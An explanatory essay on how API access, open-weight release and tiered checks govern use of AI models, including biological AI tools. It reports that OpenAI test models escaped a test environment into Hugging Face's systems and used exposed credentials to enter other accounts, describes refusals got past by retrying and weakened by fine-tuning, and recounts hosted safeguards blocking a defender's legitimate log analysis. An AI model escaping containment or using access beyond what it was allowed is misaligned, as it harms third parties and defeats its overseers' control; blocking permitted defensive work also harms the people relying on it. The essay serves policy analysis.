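# API access to AI models: using a model without holding it, and how far that protects it

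## What an API exposes and what it withholds

An application programming interface (API) is a defined way for one program to send requests to another and receive answers. In AI, the term usually means a way to use a model that runs on someone else's machines. A customer's program sends an input over the internet, and the organisation that hosts the model (the provider) runs the model on it and returns the output. The main alternative is an open-weight release, in which the developer publishes the model's files for anyone to download and run. This choice applies to general-purpose language models and to biological AI tools, which are models trained on biological data to predict or design things such as proteins or genomes.

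### The parts of a model

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, divides a model into code, training data and weights. The code sets out the model's architecture and algorithms. A reviewer may be able to judge the developer's methods from the code alone, but the code does nothing useful until somebody trains the model. The training data is the material the model learns from. The weights are the numbers it learned, and together with the code they are enough to run it.

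With the code, the data and enough computing power, a technically competent person can train a model of equivalent performance. How hard it is to get that computing power depends on the model. When Microsoft released the chatbot model DialoGPT in 2019, it told users that rebuilding the training set from Reddit would take a day or two and about 700 gigabytes of disk space, and that eight V100 graphics processors could train the largest version in several hours. For a model of that size, publishing the code and data comes close to publishing the model. Where training costs far more, Carter and Butchello accept that a developer can release code and data and still control access because few people can afford to train the model, but this protection would end if the cost fell far enough.

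Someone who holds a model's code and weights can run it at full capability on their own hardware without having to train it. They can fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller, chosen set of data) and pass it on without the developer knowing. They can also remove safeguards such as watermarks or systems that screen requests. Carter and Butchello assert that safeguards can be removed without testing the claim, but anyone who has the files can edit a safeguard that is part of them. The developer also can't take back a full release, because some version of the model will probably stay in circulation.

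### One request and its answer

An API provides none of these parts. *Create chat completion*, a page of OpenAI's developer documentation, gives a minimal example of what it does provide. A program sends a request, or query, that names a model (GPT-6 Astra) and contains an instruction to be a helpful assistant and a user's message, "Hello!". The response contains one line of text that greets the user and offers help, a code for why the model stopped writing, and a count of 19 tokens in and 10 tokens out. A token is a piece of text, often part of a word, that a language model reads or writes as one unit.

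The model writes its answer one token at a time. At each step it computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which in DialoGPT's case has 50,257 entries. It then turns the scores into probabilities and draws the next token from them. If *z*ᵢ is the logit of token *i*, the probability of that token is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

and its log-probability is the logarithm of that number:

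log *p*ᵢ = *z*ᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

In plain sampling, a token's log-probability is its logit (the model's raw score for that token) minus a term that is the same for every token. The difference between two tokens' log-probabilities therefore equals the difference between their logits, so anyone who sees the log-probabilities learns something about the raw scores. Settings such as temperature rescale the logits before this calculation.

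OpenAI's API returns log-probabilities only if the caller asks for them. The caller can get one for each token in the answer and for up to 20 of the most likely candidates at each position, although not every model supports every setting. In an example from OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a model sorts a headline about a tennis champion's debut with a symphony orchestra into one of four categories. It gives "Art" a log-probability of −0.028 (97.23%) and "Sports" −4.278 (1.39%), which makes "Art" about 70 times as likely. Callers can also change the scores with a setting named logit_bias, which adds a number between −100 and 100 to a chosen token's logit before the next token is sampled. In the headline example, adding 5 to "Sports" should put it ahead, since the gap between the two log-probabilities is 4.25.

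No field in the response holds the model's weights, code or training data. The response includes the number of tokens the model used for reasoning before its final answer, but not the text of that reasoning (the reasoning trace).

The provider also decides how long the model stays available. OpenAI lists 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for the original GPT-4, and customers who want to keep using it have no copy to run.

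### Having the tool without the information

In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) observes that software is both information and a tool. A file of model weights is information that people can inspect, copy and share. On the right computer, it is also a tool that can write the conclusion of an essay or sort social media posts into political categories. Anyone who receives the weights gets both, but a developer can let people use the tool while keeping the information. Shevlane uses "structured access" to mean letting people use a model under controlled conditions without giving them the means to modify or reproduce it. He compares this to a laboratory that prints DNA to order, which screens the orders and gives customers the DNA but keeps the printing capability.

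He divides the controls into two groups. *Use controls* govern who may use the system, for what purpose, and what it will do for them. A developer can build them into the software or into the procedure for getting access. For example, a developer that does not want its language model used for medical diagnosis could remove medical text from the training data, or leave the model unchanged and turn away customers who want it for diagnosis. *Modification and reproduction controls* stop users from altering the system, or building another version of it, in a way that bypasses the use controls.

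The use controls depend on this protection. A user with the weights could retrain the model to learn a capability that the developer deliberately left out. A user with the training code and data could rerun the training after removing the penalty for unsafe behaviour from the loss function, the formula that scores the model's errors. Vetting customers achieves little if one of them can pass an unrestricted copy to everyone the provider turned away. The obvious precautions are to keep the weights and training code private and to secure the servers that hold them. Shevlane adds a quota on queries, because a user could also train a new model on the old one's answers, a technique known as distillation.

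None of this strictly requires an API. Shevlane describes ways of protecting a model that runs on the user's own hardware, such as encrypting the weights, or making the network so sensitive to changes in its weights that fine-tuning ruins it. But he calls local deployment "an uphill struggle" because the developer cannot watch what happens on another person's computer. A developer can also share only a model's outputs and offer no interface. DeepMind initially did this with AlphaFold 2, its protein-structure model, when it gave biologists predictions for proteins associated with COVID-19. For Shevlane, the important condition is that the model runs on hardware the users do not possess.

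### Why withholding one piece does not work

Much of the earlier debate on releasing AI research was about which information to publish and which to hold back. Shevlane doubts that any such selection can separate good uses from bad ones. Selective disclosure works for facts, as when a person shares one item of a medical record and keeps the rest private. But a model is closer to a set of instructions, and the same instructions can serve harmful and beneficial ends. He therefore claims that "there exists no sweet spot" between knowing too little to run the model at all and knowing enough to do anything with it.

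His example is DialoGPT, which Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained on 147 million conversation-like exchanges from Reddit. They published the weights and the training code but withheld the generation code, which turns the model's scores into sentences, "owing to occasional toxic outputs". Without that code, a user gets only the scores the model assigns to tokens.

The missing piece was easy to replace. By 6 January 2020, two months after the release, Microsoft's code page for the project listed substitutes written by outsiders. The project's web page, Microsoft's *DialoGPT* (2019), pointed readers to a ten-line version. The precaution therefore kept out only people who would not look for ten lines of code, and as Shevlane says, willingness to look is a very imprecise guide to how responsibly someone will behave.

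DialoGPT is weak evidence for a general rule, though, because the withheld generation step was easy to rebuild. The model shares its architecture with GPT-2, an earlier model from OpenAI, and the generation step is a generic loop that scores the candidates, picks a token and repeats. Withholding something expensive would have worked better, as Carter and Butchello argue about computing costs. Even then, the barrier would filter people by their resources rather than their intentions, so I think the narrower form of Shevlane's claim, that partial disclosure cannot discriminate between uses, still holds. Shevlane also omits that Zhang and colleagues ran an invitation-only demonstration of the chatbot with toxicity controls switched on, which helps his case. The demonstration was structured access on a small scale, but the accompanying release made it easy to avoid.

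In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Shevlane argues that selective disclosure has two further weaknesses. Recipients can pass information on to people the developer would never have chosen, and the developer cannot take it back after a change of mind. Shevlane connects the second weakness to the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that a technology's effects are already irreversible by the time they are clear. A provider that hosts its model can wait for evidence of harm and then restrict or end access.

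### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

OpenAI tried both approaches within eighteen months. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. It released only a much smaller version, citing "concerns about malicious applications" in its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019). MIT Technology Review reported that some researchers thought this a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt. In May OpenAI recast the policy as a "staged release" of progressively larger versions, and in November it published the code and weights of the largest, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

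Shevlane counts GPT-2 as selective disclosure. OpenAI used size as a proxy for danger, but the smaller versions were also worse at harmless tasks. OpenAI also had no control over what people did with the versions it released. The developer Adam King put them behind his own public website, as OpenAI noted in its six-month review, and Zhang and colleagues built versions of DialoGPT from GPT-2 weights. Neither use was malicious, but in both cases someone other than OpenAI decided who could use the resulting system and how.

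OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-3 and, in June 2020, opened a "text in, text out" API as a private beta for approved customers. It gave three reasons for not publishing the models (OpenAI, 2020). Selling access would help pay for its research. The models were so large and expensive to run that few organisations other than big companies could have used them. And an API would make it easier to respond to misuse, whereas with an open-source model "access cannot be adjusted if it turns out to have harmful applications". Both commercial interest and caution were reasons to keep the weights, so we can't infer from the decision alone how much each mattered.

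Hosting a large model can widen access to it, because a published file is of little use to someone without the hardware or expertise to run it. Carter and Butchello make the same argument for biology, where an API can bring a tool to scientists who could never have set it up themselves.

Hosting leaves decisions about a model's use with the provider. Shevlane raises this objection himself and answers that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access. That would require an outside body with real authority, and he acknowledges that OpenAI decided for itself which applications of GPT-3 to permit. He also argues, reasonably, that handing out copies distributes less power than people suppose, because each user becomes free to use the technology but gains no say over how others use it.

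The case for API access as a form of protection rests on two claims. The first is that the provider can govern use because every request passes through its machines. The second is that users cannot obtain the model because the weights stay on those machines. A provider could guard its weights well and still supervise its customers badly, but its control over use depends on users not obtaining the model. If users can rebuild the model, or something close to it, from the answers they receive, they can run the copy without the provider's rules. The provider cannot remove this risk by withholding all answers and still offer a service.

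## How a provider controls use of a hosted model

The provider of a hosted model can stop, limit or record a request at several points. Before the model runs, the provider can check the customer's account and recent use, and screen the text of the request. Afterwards, it can screen the answer, keep a log and act on what the log shows. Providers use different combinations of these controls.

### The path of one query

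Each query includes an API key, a secret string that ties it to an account. The server rejects the request if the key is missing or the provider has cancelled it. The key also lets the provider apply quotas and bans to the account. But it doesn't necessarily identify the person sending the request. When a customer builds an application on the model, thousands of people may use it through one key, and the provider may know none of them. Some providers verify customers before offering them riskier capabilities, which tells them more about who holds the key.

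The provider next applies a rate limit, which caps how many queries or tokens an account may use in a given time. This restrains anything that needs volume, such as mass-produced spam. However, the limit applies equally to harmful and harmless requests, and a person with several accounts has several allowances.

The provider can then screen the text of the request, often with a classifier, a model trained to sort text into categories. The provider's rules determine the categories. Shevlane describes how OpenAI treated some uses of GPT-3 as generally safe (extracting keywords from a passage), banned others (spam) and judged the rest case by case, including social media posts. Such rules depend on the user's purpose, which a classifier can't always infer from the text, since two people with opposite aims can send the same request.

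If the request passes, the model runs on it. Developers use refusal training to teach models to decline harmful requests, and an application can place the user's text in a template with its own instructions. Shevlane gives the example of a chatbot meant only for mathematics. The application puts a few sample exchanges before each user's question, including one that turns away a question about a presidential candidate, in the hope that the model will continue the pattern. Refusal training and templates only make some answers more likely than others, so neither guarantees the result. The provider can still see the prompts, and could notice if the application's developer let the chatbot be used for more than the developer had promised.

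Checking the model's answer can catch problems that checking the request misses, as when an ordinary-looking question draws out dangerous detail. Neither check can determine what a person will do with the answer, because that is not in the text. Checking queries one at a time also does not limit what a user can assemble from many individually harmless answers.

The log of requests and answers lets the provider's staff search for patterns over weeks or across accounts. It doesn't stop anything by itself, and it means the provider holds customers' material. Shevlane thinks providers can monitor use while preserving privacy, but keeping less of that material gives staff less to search.

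The provider can also act after the model has answered. It can ban an account, or it can tighten a rule, withdraw a feature or replace the model for every user at once. These measures come too late for answers already sent, and a banned user may return under another name. Replacing the model also affects customers who did nothing wrong.

### What a downloaded model can keep

Some of these controls, though not the log, have counterparts on a user's own computer. A developer can sell copies of a model that run only with a valid licence key, and can let the licence expire, which works as a crude ban. It can also ship a filter with the model or build in a counter that limits use. Shevlane expects licence keys to be less secure than the hosted equivalent. Filters and counters have the same problem, because the user they are meant to restrain holds the files.

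An open-weight release usually leaves the developer with even less control. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compared open and closed models on hacking tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists monitoring, classifiers and user bans among the measures that require control over access. Developers cannot apply these measures to every copy once the weights are public. Refusal training remains in the released weights, but people who have them can often reverse it easily.

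AISI's testers did not need to go that far with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. It occasionally refused their tasks, mainly in reverse engineering, but they got past the refusals by repeating the attempt a few times. A user can also retry a request to a hosted model, but the provider has a record of the attempts and can close the account.

A company that hosts someone else's open-weight model can apply the whole sequence of controls to its own customers. Customers who dislike its rules can move to another host or run the model themselves, so the controls only restrict those who stay.

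### Keeping the weights from theft

A thief who takes the weights gets the model without any of the provider's outer checks. The usual starting point on this problem is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research organisation RAND. They identified 38 attack vectors and estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each, from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced state operations. They also defined five security levels, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, the security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

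The top level, SL5, now has a standard, which is in its first revision. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes SL5 as security that could plausibly defeat top-priority operations by the world's most capable cyber institutions. It lists expertise years ahead of what is publicly known as one of these attackers' advantages.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes buildings that would meet that level while running trained models. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and connects some of them through data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. Engineers would use formal methods to prove mathematically that the most important parts meet their specifications. RAND holds that operators could build such centres today with proven technology, but it recommends detailed design and prototyping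 as the next step, so nobody has yet shown this at scale.

This design offers the strongest protection available for hosted weights, but its limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make it unsuitable for general use. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. An ordinary commercial API, through which most people use hosted weights, has to accept connections from anyone with an account and run software that the provider can update often.

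Companies may spend too little on the security that suits a hosted model. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo accepts that AI companies have strong reasons to guard their intellectual property but argues that they bear only a fraction of the harm from a breach. If a foreign state planted a backdoor in a model for use in wartime, the company's peacetime profits would not suffer. Competition makes the problem worse, because a company that invests heavily in security falls behind rivals that do not.

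Even perfect protection of a model's weights would not protect the methods used to build it. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the 2024 framework to the techniques and design knowledge that improve AI systems, and identifies 44 attack vectors. Someone can learn some of these insights from a short conversation or by watching a screen. A rival with enough of them and enough computing power can train a comparable model without using the original's weights or API.

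### Stolen keys and supervised fine-tuning

The account controls depend on each key being used by the customer who received it. If a customer resells a key or someone steals it, the provider's records still show the original account, and the new user benefits from whatever trust the provider has given that account. The provider may notice a sudden change in use and can then cancel the key, but until then the new user has the same access as the customer.

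Exposed credentials do get used. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that its own models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Its review also found a few cases in which the models had located publicly exposed credentials and used them to enter accounts on other services. Those credentials were not necessarily keys to AI models, so the case shows only that an automated system can find and exploit exposed credentials.

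API fine-tuning gives customers another way around the provider's controls. The customer uploads examples, the provider trains a copy of the model on them, and the customer sends queries to that copy. This training may weaken the model's refusals, even though the customer never holds the weights. *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions* (Kembery and Reed, 2024) treats fine-tuning as its own "access style", separate from chat and from inspecting or modifying the weights. It recommends that companies test what a model can do under each style before offering that style, because safeguards that work in chat may fail once users can train the model.

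Shevlane recommends that the developer vet proposed modifications on safety and ethical grounds. The provider can read the uploaded examples but cannot tell from them how the trained copy will behave, so it also has to test the copy and keep screening the queries that customers send to it. If the copy behaves badly, the provider can delete it, which it could not do if the customer had trained a downloaded model.

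Researchers who want to study a model's internals raise a similar problem. Shevlane suggests that they upload their analysis tool to the developer, who would run it on the model and send back the results. He does not settle how much they could learn this way before they knew enough to rebuild the model.

### When an open-weight model can do the same job

Even a provider that does all of this well controls only its own model. Someone it refuses can try another, and if an open-weight model does the job equally well, the refusal only delays them a little. Withholding a capability protects most when no other available model has it, so it matters how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

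In May 2026 Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put the average lag of open-weight models behind the leading model since January at four months. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, they took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The lag was the time between the two dates.

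The result depends on what counts as catching up. Edwards and Emberson resampled the benchmark scores and counted an open-weight model as having caught up with an older leader if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. When they required a strictly higher score, the lag grew to six months. Some comparisons are close. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scores 151.60, below the 153.45 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from the previous November, but their uncertainty ranges overlap widely.

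On average, the best open-weight model on a given day scored 8 points below the leading model, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers tune them more for the public ones, and companies with closed models do not always release their best ones.

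For hacking, the more pressing case, AISI found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by four to seven months. It gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. A longer test simulated a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in this test as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months before it.

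The simulated network had no active defenders, and AISI considers the comparison on its few such networks weaker evidence than the one on short tasks. AISI's earlier internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had shown a lag of six to ten months, so the gap had narrowed. Open-weight models may still not quickly match the large jump that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, significantly below the newest closed models.

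Later estimates fall in much the same range. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) applies a cyber version of Epoch's index and places GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, six to seven months behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days that open-weight models took to reach earlier leading scores. As of 3 December, it put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon Ergo 177 days behind. These methods differ too much for their results to show a trend, but all of them give a lag of months.

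People who can download a model may also lack the hardware to run it. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* covers a September 2026 report by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser and an advocate of open models. Mozilla's own estimate of the lag was 4.4 months, but that estimate compares models running on hosted services. The weights of Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's configuration for running it lists 64 or more accelerators (specialised AI chips). The best open-weight model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top of the index Mozilla used, and the best that fits on one graphics processor scored 23 points below.

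The need for hardware protects less against misuse than those figures suggest, because people can rent an open-weight model from a host. Mozilla found that eight of the ten most used models in August on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models, were open-weight. A user who wants a more permissive provider can choose among hosts, and needs their own hardware only if they want privacy from every provider.

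AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before similar capabilities spread without safeguards. This is a sound reason to withhold a new capability, but it weakens each month as open-weight models catch up. Once an open-weight model performs a task just as well, the provider's refusal mostly inconveniences users who would have preferred to keep using the hosted model.

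### Hugging Face and its breach logs

The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 showed how serious that drawback can be. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attack began with a malicious dataset that ran code on one of its processing machines. An autonomous AI system then collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. The security team wanted to use language models for a first reading of a log of more than 17,000 events.

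Hugging Face's team first tried leading models through commercial APIs, but the company did not say which models. The analysis required submitting real attack commands and exploit code in bulk, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own infrastructure. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and that neither the attacker's data nor the credentials in it left the company's systems.

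The safeguards blocked Hugging Face because they screened content without knowing its purpose, and a defender's evidence contains the same commands as an attacker's plan. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* attributes the failure to limits on what the provider could check, since the models were capable of the work. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy technology, proposes that such requests carry verifiable proof of who sent them and where the logs came from, so that the provider could grant a narrow exception. OpenMined is promoting its own framework, and although proof of origin would have distinguished Hugging Face from an anonymous user, it would not show much about what an authorised person later does with the analysis.

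Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI announced that the attackers were its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had been testing internally for hacking ability. For the test, OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and switched off the classifiers that screen customers' requests. The attacking models therefore ran without the safeguards that customers face, while safeguards on commercial APIs had obstructed the victim. OpenAI has since given Hugging Face access to its trusted-access programme for cybersecurity work.

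People drew different lessons from this. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, argued that limiting American models on tasks that Chinese models perform just makes the United States less competitive. His argument holds where the open-weight model is equally good, as it may have been for reading logs, but not for capabilities that only the newest closed models have. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that defenders cannot risk using tools that refuse to examine malicious code or get their account flagged during an incident. His business depends on open models, but its own disclosure is more measured. In it, the company writes that the episode is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advises defenders to have a capable model of their own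 ready in advance.

Anyone who follows that advice needs hardware and staff, and must then defend the model too. Forlini also reports that the security company Sysdig had found ransomware aimed at trained models on corporate networks. These models are expensive to replace and may have no backup.

### Who should hold the controls

Hugging Face could leave because it had engineers, machines and an alternative. A customer without them has to accept the provider's decision, which is the core of the objection that hosting centralises power. Shevlane divides the objection into two worries: companies that sell access may decide badly who should get what, and they may not have to answer for their decisions. Kembery and Reed share both worries. They found in 2024 that companies' access decisions were ad hoc and opaque, and they point out that the same arrangement can attract more paying customers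 and make malicious users more capable.

Shevlane replies that outsiders could set the rules. Just as governments already forbid shops to sell alcohol to children, they could forbid developers to supply capabilities that undermine other laws. An independent hub could also host models from many developers and employ experts to decide who gets access to each. Shevlane also doubts that freely available copies of models would help the weak most. Handcuffs are widely available, but the people who benefit from them are police officers, who have the legal authority to make arrests. Similarly, employees cannot use workplace surveillance software to monitor their boss. Hosting could even restrain the powerful, if providers refused to serve governments that wanted AI for political repression.

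The handcuffs argument applies to technologies that give one person power over another, so it applies poorly to the breach logs. Hugging Face was not seeking power over anyone, and it benefited a good deal from being able to work without permission.

Governments have begun to gain authority over providers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand corrective measures from providers of general-purpose models, whether hosted or open-weight. OpenMined notes that regulators have more practical leverage over hosted models, because the provider can still restrict or end access. Forlini reports that in June the Trump administration used export controls to block distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after hearing of a way around Fable's cyber safeguards.

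These powers answer the complaint that companies decide alone, but they do not give users a say. A customer who loses a model to an export order is no better off than one who loses it to a change in company policy. Kembery and Reed propose, more modestly, that companies publish in advance the conditions under which they will grant or revoke each kind of access. Customers could then plan around the rules, and outsiders could contest them. Heavier use of the controls may also reduce the number of models they cover. OpenMined cites reports that government pressure on hosted models is pushing some developers towards open weights, which no provider can be made to switch off.

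## How tiered access matches users to risk

Kembery and Reed recommend that providers publish their conditions of access in advance. To do this, a provider needs a rule for deciding who may use which model and in what form. Carter and Butchello have worked out such a rule in some detail for biological AI tools. Under their approach, called managed access, only users who pass certain checks can get a tool that might help someone cause biological harm, and the checks become stricter as the risk rises.

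The framework has two principles. Access should depend on a tool's level of risk, so low-risk tools carry few or no restrictions. Developers should also balance security against equitable access, because a vaccine-design tool does little for public health if the scientists who need it can't use it.

### Risk levels and forms of access

A tool's risk level depends mainly on its misuse-relevant capabilities, such as whether someone could use it to make a pathogen more harmful or to get a dangerous sequence past screening. Carter and Butchello list misuse scenarios like these for eight types of tool, from protein engineering to laboratory automation. They also name three factors that can raise the level:

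- The developer trained or validated the tool on new experimental data. Data on pathogens are scarce, so a tool built on fresh measurements may be able to do things that no other tool can.
- The tool can produce working designs very different from anything in nature, especially if laboratory tests have confirmed them.
- The tool works across a wide range of organisms.

The main table of the framework sets out who may have each kind of access. The examples are also Carter and Butchello's.

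| Risk level | Example | Full model (code, data and weights) | Access through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other proteins or small molecules | All users | All users |
| 2, low | A general model of proteins or genomes that nobody has validated experimentally | Identifiable, legitimate users | All users |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a gene-therapy virus that evade existing immunity | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to access the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
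| 4, high | Trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experiments on their variants | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that requires the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to access the tool |

Developers who share the full model should set appropriate limits on passing it on, and those who offer an API should supervise its use.

From level 2 upward, API access requires the checks that the full model requires one level lower. For example, a user who wants a level 4 tool through an API has to pass the same checks as one who wants the weights of a level 3 tool. Carter and Butchello justify the lighter checks on the grounds that the provider keeps control over a hosted tool. With the full model, the initial check is the provider's last reliable chance to stop misuse.

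This reasoning supports reducing the checks somewhat, but the framework doesn't show that one level is the right amount. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that many methods of supervising biological tools are underdeveloped. The reduction is not justified when a provider offers an API but never looks at the queries.

An API's ease of use also helps malicious people who lack powerful computers or programming skills. Language models may be making downloaded tools easier to use too. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, tested seven agents (language models that can operate other software) and found that they could perform initial interactions with biological tools. If agents become able to install and run downloaded tools reliably, a lack of technical skill will prevent less misuse, and the case for checking people before they download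 will be stronger.

### The checks

At level 1, anyone may use or redistribute the tool without a check.

For "identifiable, legitimate users", the provider runs an automated check of an email address or phone number and looks for an affiliation with an institution or group that has a legitimate interest in biological AI tools. Evidence can include an institutional email address, membership of a relevant group, or a reasonable explanation of the affiliation. If the provider doesn't know the institution, it looks for a website or other public information.

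When users must also have "a reason to access the tool", the provider checks their identity more closely, by phone, video call or government-issued identification. It also checks that they belong to the scientific community. It can look for publications, conference appearances or an ORCID (a self-registered researcher identifier), or check that the user's company does relevant work. If these checks are inconclusive, the provider can ask for an explanation. Users should also complete a training module on preventing misuse, if one exists.

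Despite this category's name, most of these checks establish who the user is. The provider verifies what users plan to do only in the next category, for those with "a specific project". There, it examines project plans and may ask for grant documents, look for evidence that the institution supports or oversees the work, or contact a colleague who knows about it.

Carter and Butchello modelled these checks on those of companies that make DNA to order. The US health department (HHS, 2023) recommends that such companies verify every customer's identity and, when an order contains a sequence of concern, follow up to check that it is legitimate. For high-risk orders, the companies often go further than level 4 of the framework by asking for signed approval from an institution's biosafety officer.

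The framework can be more lenient because a biological AI tool produces only a design, which someone still has to turn into physical material. A person who passes the tool's checks under false pretences may therefore face another check when ordering DNA. But that second check is weaker against AI designs. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) explains that screening has often relied on similarity to known hazardous sequences, and AI tools can produce sequences that look different but function the same way. A tool that can do this deserves stricter checks, because it weakens the DNA screening that would otherwise justify lighter ones.

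### A researcher at a little-known institute

Suppose a researcher at a small institute wants to use the level 3 tool in the table, which designs variants of adeno-associated virus. Gene therapies commonly use this virus to carry genes into a patient's cells. Some patients are already immune to the virus, which can block the treatment, so a variant that evades this immunity could help them. Immune evasion would be dangerous in a harmful virus, but the tool is unlikely to work on viruses other than the one it was trained on. Carter and Butchello therefore rate it as medium risk.

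She first asks for API access, which requires only that she be an identifiable, legitimate user. The provider confirms her email address and, having never heard of the institute, looks at its website. If the institute has no email system of its own, she can point to her membership of a research group or explain her affiliation. She does not need publications, a passport or a project plan. Once she has access, the provider can monitor her queries. It might flag requests about another virus, and it might make further checks if she sends a very large number of requests.

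Later she asks for the weights, because she wants to fine-tune the model on her laboratory's unpublished measurements. The provider now arranges a video call or asks for her identification, and looks for evidence that she is part of the scientific community. If she has published little, the decision may depend largely on whether her explanation convinces the provider. Carter and Butchello want providers to accept scientific needs, such as reproducing a result or developing a model further, as legitimate reasons whenever possible, so her purpose should count in her favour. She would not have to document her project, although she would for the weights of a level 4 tool.

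She would also have to accept a licence that forbids her to share the model. Carter and Butchello suggest that a provider might require a signature rather than a click. But once she has downloaded the weights, the provider cannot directly check whether she keeps to the licence. It could instead let her work with the weights on protected machines that prevent downloads, or offer fine-tuning through the API. Either might meet her scientific need while leaving the provider some supervision.

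### Rating the tools

The example takes the tool's level as given, but developers have to work it out. Carter and Butchello would prefer a full assessment by people who understand how weapons programmes work, where they get stuck and who might attempt one, but many developers have no access to such people. The framework gives them scenarios, factors and examples but no formula, so two careful developers could put the same tool at different levels. The examples also do not show how to weigh the factors against each other. The level 2 model works across many forms of life, while the level 3 model works on one virus, so a dangerous capability can evidently outweigh breadth.

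For a more detailed rubric, Carter and Butchello refer developers to the *Global Risk Index for AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and RAND Europe published in September 2025. Zakaria (2026), one of the project's researchers, describes the method in a slide presentation, *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*. The team defined eight categories of tool and found 890 tools in the literature, 196 through experts and 45 through targeted searches, for a total of 1,131. (Chan and colleagues give the total as 1,107.) The team narrowed these to 367 that might have frontier capabilities, and then to 57 that covered a variety of tasks, designs and misuse-relevant capabilities. They rated each of the 57 on its misuse-relevant capabilities, maturity and availability, and combined the ratings into a single score.

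RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of the 57 tools it assessed "Red", or high concern, and 15 "Amber", which calls for a case-by-case follow-up. The other 29 needed no immediate action. The index covered a selection of advanced tools, so these proportions can't be assumed to hold for all biological AI tools.

The most widely repeated finding is that eight of the 13 high-concern tools (61.5%) were fully open source. However, availability was part of the score, so an open tool was more likely to end up in that group. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accordingly describes these tools as having high misuse potential because of both their capabilities and their accessibility. In a more useful result from the index, Chan and colleagues found that misuse-relevant capability and accessibility were not correlated. Tiered access requires tighter restrictions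 on more capable tools, but the developers of those tools were apparently no more inclined to restrict them.

Assigning tiers by the composite score would also cause a problem because the score depends partly on how available a tool already is. If a developer restricted a high-scoring tool, its score would fall, and the lower score might then seem to justify opening it again. A developer should first rate what the tool can do and then decide how available to make it. Carter and Butchello avoid the problem by recommending the index's capability rubric instead.

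The ratings are also only a starting point. Biological tools are hard to test directly. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* warns that using one to design a new virus and then measuring its virulence would probably be too dangerous and costly. GovAI suggests that governments begin by regularly reviewing published evidence of dangerous capabilities. Zakaria recommends urgently examining the priority tools in more depth, with evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw out harmful behaviour).

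Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the index does not name the 57 tools, so a developer can't look up its own. They think the omission is deliberate, since a list of the most dangerous tools would also help people who want to misuse them. RAND is developing a successor that will add new tools as they appear. It will include a calculator in which developers enter their model's characteristics and release plans and get a calibrated self-assessment, though not a safety certificate.

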